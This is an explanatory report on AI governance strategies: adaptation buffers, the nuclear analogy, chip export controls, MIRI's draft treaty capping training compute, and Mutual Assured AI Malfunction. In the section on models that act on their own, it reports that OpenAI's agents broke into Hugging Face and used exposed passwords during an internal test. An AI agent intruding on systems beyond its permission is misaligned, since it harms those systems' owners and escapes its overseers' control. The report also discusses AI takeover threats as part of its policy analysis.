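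As with nuclear technology, governments can monitor the part of AI development that is hardest to hide, the large computing clusters that train frontier models. They can also allow a country to use the technology on condition that inspectors can see how it is used. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them propose controlling advanced chips much as inspectors control nuclear material. Critics reply that AI is digital, hard to detect, useful throughout the economy and largely controlled by private companies.

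The nuclear comparison fails mainly because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Weighing a country's uranium and checking the result against its records can reveal a theft, but copying weights leaves the original untouched. Someone who steals weights also has the finished product, whereas someone who steals the plans for an enrichment plant still has to build it and find uranium. Shipping enriched uranium abroad reduces what a country can do, but deleting a model achieves little if someone else has a copy.

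Nuclear latency is also a stricter arrangement than managed tolerance. Inspectors accept a country's nuclear plant because the country would still have to take further steps to get a bomb, and they might detect those steps. Mythos Preview could already write working exploits, so there was no remaining step to watch for. The closest equivalent in AI would be to allow models that are good at coding but stop development before they can attack well-defended systems. That would be difficult, since Anthropic says its model's hacking ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning.

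Nuclear inspectors also had decades to learn from their failures. They largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and governments then gave them broader powers in countries that agreed to them. A buffer of several months would leave little time to correct a mistake like that.

### Engineered pathogens

Managed tolerance works best when defenders can fix a weakness quickly and permanently, as they sometimes can with software. People are much harder to protect from pathogens. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. An attacker could also design a pathogen to evade a particular vaccine.

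Toner therefore recommends measures that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and pay for vaccines that work against many strains. These measures take years to put in place, but governments can start long before the danger is clear.

In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun. If biology skills spread as fast as general ability does, a model at that level could have run on a consumer graphics chip by early 2026. Biology skills may not spread that fast, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields. But vaccines and stockpiles would not have been ready in a year, so the case for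 keeping models restricted for longer is stronger in biology.

In Commey's model, too, controlled access is better than publication if the loss from publishing is large and irreversible enough, however quickly attackers find substitutes. Removing the most dangerous knowledge from a model might also give defences more time to catch up, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that this could hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

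Toner concedes that the strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly. Defenders would have to deal with several new threats at once, perhaps during an economic or international crisis, and the people and money needed for one buffer would already be committed to another.

### Models that act on their own

An adaptation buffer gives defenders time only if the danger comes from people who do not yet have the model. If the model itself acts without permission, the danger begins as soon as the first copy exists. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so defenders had no buffer against that kind of harm.

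Limited access does not solve this problem, since a trusted partner can also lose control of a model. Some adaptation still helps. Patched systems are harder for both people and AI to break into, and OpenAI's agents could not have used the exposed passwords if someone had secured them. Bernardi and colleagues also consider the danger that people will gradually hand important decisions to AI systems. Society would have time to notice and respond to that.

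But defences built for today's attackers may not stop a model that is more capable than the people defending against it. Toner says the case for adaptation does not apply to AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools but none of controlling machines smarter than themselves. Restrictions aimed at the frontier, such as export controls on chips, seem more realistic to Toner for that danger, because few organisations can build the computing clusters that the most advanced models require.

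## Preventing a capability: training caps, chip controls and sabotage

Defenders can do little to adapt to some dangers, possibly including a model that acts against human control. Some researchers want governments to act before such capabilities exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues in detail that governments will lose the chance if they wait. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI.

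### Why control is cheapest before training

A company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the finished weights can run it on a few. So a government only has to watch the small number of data centres large enough for training before the model exists, but may have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy afterwards.

Deleting the model does not restore the situation before it was trained, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves checkpoints along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a complete, tamper-proof log might miss a copy that somebody extracted by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and the developer is in the best position to extract one this way.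 If the US government had wanted Mythos Preview gone in April 2026, Anthropic could have deleted it, but China could not have verified that every copy was gone.

Deletion still makes theft harder, and a government that trusts its own companies may be satisfied with it. But a promise to delete is a poor basis for the agreement between rivals that Barnett has in mind.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table shows the main ones.

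| Group | What could happen | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread to places that nobody tracks | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Owners learn to fool the devices that monitor chips | Yes |
| Training limits | Companies learn to train one model across many small clusters | With difficulty |
| Training limits | Better methods cut the computing power that a model needs | Almost impossible |
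| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, publishes it or loses control of it | Almost impossible |
| Politics | The economy comes to depend on ever better AI | With difficulty |
| Politics | Governments refuse to let rivals inspect them | Yes |

These problems make one another worse. For example, a more efficient training method is more dangerous if smugglers have scattered chips around the world, because more people outside the monitored data centres can use it.

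Nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, so Barnett advises governments to act early. They could require new chips to report their location, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also require developers to report what their models can do, and could exchange such information with China. These steps impose a fairly small burden, so it makes sense to take them even if the danger is uncertain. The same uncertainty is a weaker reason to ban large training runs now, because an unnecessary ban would impose a far greater burden.

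### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, draft the full treaty that Barnett's argument assumes. The draft forbids developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell how close a new model will come to that level, the draft limits the number of computing operations used in training.

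| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

The training cap of 10²⁴ operations is strict. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, and its technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

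Other treaty proposals set different caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give a number. The prohibited level is 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues defend their low figure by arguing that a cap set too high could be fatal, and they expect better methods to make models of any given size more capable.

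The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto any decision. Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run.

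To make this enforceable, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could watch the chips directly, use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Slow cables between chips would also hinder training while still allowing finished models to run, because with the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster for training than for running a finished model.

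New chips would be easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

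The draft treaty has a gap just below its 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the weights of the largest open models that Barnett describes take up. Someone with a stolen model could probably run it, though slowly, on a cluster too small to monitor. The treaty therefore has to stop anyone from training dangerous models.

### How long a cap would hold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the amount needed falls *r*-fold a year, the time until it fits under a cap is

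*t* = log(10²⁶ ÷ cap) ÷ log(*r*).

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Fits under the 10²⁴ cap after | Needs no approval (10²²) after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could create the capability within about four years without exceeding the cap, though inspectors would still have to approve the training run. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

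The limit on small clusters adds some protection because it would make a secret run near the cap very slow. Sixteen H100s at full capacity need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. But the technical body would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and each cut would bring smaller clusters under inspection. If this continued long enough, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

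The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. The main reason for the restrictions is the steady progress shown in the table, but a single discovery can also bring years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the slowest rate.

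The table may be too pessimistic about a world with such a treaty. Researchers made the past gains while free to run large experiments, and a cap would prevent many of those. However, forbidden research is much harder to detect than a data centre. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it, in the hope that this will work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

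In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so governments could let people run them freely. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025, because METR's November 2026 estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If models can do the research that the treaty forbids, interviews with human researchers will not detect it. A treaty signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible to do reliably.

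### Chip controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is a limited form of prevention, because it aims to keep Chinese companies from training the strongest models while American companies continue to train them.

US controls on chip exports to China have changed repeatedly. In July 2025 the White House let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China. In January 2026 the government stopped refusing licences by default for more powerful chips such as the H200 and began judging applications case by case, under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

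Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. In May, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever those companies operated (BIS, 2026). The rules covered renting less clearly. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

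A rule that took effect on 19 November requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except for those by American companies that report every month.

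The rule covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law to give it this authority.

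The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full capacity, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two weeks but would need more than four years for 10²⁶. The rule could therefore seriously hinder the largest training runs, but a Chinese company could stay within it and still train a model that MIRI's treaty would prohibit.

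There is some evidence of delay from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. They say Zhipu, also called Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. They also say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next flagship could slip to mid-2027.

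The new rule can't explain all of this, since it was only days old when the reports appeared. Zhipu's model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would have a quicker effect, while limits on rented chips would matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six.

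In mid-2025 Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. The chip shortage hurt Chinese companies more in serving customers than in training models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Singh, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. He did not say whether they had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

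Chip controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. They could not have prevented the dangerous capabilities of 2026, which appeared first at American companies. They may also make a later treaty harder to enforce. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to run their models on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the supply chain that Barnett wants to keep concentrated will have split in two, and the United States will not control the Chinese part.

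### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of prevention that does not need a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable the project. A state that expected a rival to gain overwhelming power would have good reason to make that threat, and they think major states already have the means to carry it out.

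*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, describes how the sabotage could start with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that it describes this situation and does not advocate attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further and recommend that states organise the situation deliberately by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing what would provoke an attack, and setting up ways to inspect one another's projects.

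A state first has to know what its rival is doing. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to learn a great deal. But locating a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. OpenAI took weeks to discover what its own agents had done on other people's systems, so a foreign agency could easily misjudge how close a project was to a dangerous capability.

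Better security would make this kind of deterrence harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting projects so heavily that a rival sees it as an escalation. But almost everyone who worries about dangerous models wants companies to protect the weights from theft, and Anthropic spent part of its pause in late 2026 doing so. A company can't easily keep out spies who want to steal a model without also keeping out those who only want to check on it.

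The rivals also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty, objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats it as essential that states can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the step at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger if necessary.

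They add that a red line can be vague and still work, since no country has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is not very close, because everybody would notice if the grid went down, but companies automate their research gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and nobody has treated that as a cause for war. A rival might not know when the line had been crossed, or might wrongly conclude that it had been.

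That raises the danger of escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates the same danger, and that seeking total dominance is the real aggression. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing raises the risk of escalation. This is a good reply to people who would rather race, but it doesn't answer those who prefer a treaty, under which inspectors could settle a suspicion before anyone attacked.

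Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to a state, sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, and a state whose project is sabotaged loses a further *L*. On average, trying is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*, and giving up is worth nothing. If *L* is zero, trying is never worse than giving up. For giving up to be better, *L* has to exceed a ninth of *V* if sabotage works nine times in ten, and all of *V* if it works half the time. A state that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world would put an enormous value on *V*, so deterring it would take a larger *L*.

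Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state continues its AI project despite warnings. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. That may be true, but its rival would learn of those intentions only after the warnings had failed, when the two were already close to war.

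Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also criticised MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart, and whether states could reliably retaliate or identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a few months into an insurmountable lead. They also say that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the prospect of sabotage deters a state whoever carries it out. This is right about deterrence, but a state that cannot tell who attacked it may blame the wrong country.

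Finally, the damage has to last. *Against racing to AGI* notes that an attacker may be unable to do enough damage, and predicts that better hardware and methods will make any such regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can agree on inspections. Destroying a data centre delays a project that still needs it, but achieves much less once someone has copied the finished weights elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore most effective before training ends, when the evidence that the model will be dangerous is still weak. This may be the hardest problem with MAIM to fix, because waiting for better evidence makes the attack less useful.

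### The case against prevention

Preventing dangerous capabilities also means giving up benefits. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo useful abilities, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. People would keep the models they have but would wait, possibly for decades, for better general-purpose ones. The treaty would also come too late to prevent some dangers, such as the hacking abilities that Mythos 5 and Astra already have, and it would keep defenders from training anything much stronger.

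A treaty like this would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who could train which AI systems, and officials would keep track of researchers and nearly all large AI clusters. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might hold that power. That is a strong argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doesn't would be accepting a definite expansion of government power to prevent an outcome they consider speculative, and would reasonably want firmer limits on the inspectors than the draft contains.

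The objection most likely to stop a treaty is that neither side would trust the other to comply. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while China's government would let its own companies ignore it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think inspection is nearly impossible because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. According to the article's disclosure, Claude wrote most of the part that makes this last point.

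They would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, tools and talent for as long as possible, which they estimate is five to ten years with good enforcement. But they describe how poorly enforcement works now, citing a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If American officials can't track chips through friendly countries, tracking them inside China will be even harder, though a treaty would at least provide inspectors there.

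Dodge and Hochberg's point about the legal brief is also less damaging to MIRI's draft than it seems, because the draft mainly limits how models are trained, and training at the scale it covers needs thousands of chips, a building and a power supply. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors also relied on physical measurements. Two Soviet missiles, only one of them banned, looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can yet show that an AI system is dangerous, but inspectors can count chips and measure the power they draw.

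Inspectors cannot yet reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work on a chip whose owner wants to deceive them. Under MIRI's draft, if inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Even suspicious rivals could probably accept that as proof, but nobody could then use those chips for medicine, science or defence against hackers. How much of this useful work is lost therefore depends heavily on how soon engineers can build monitoring equipment that both the American and Chinese governments trust.
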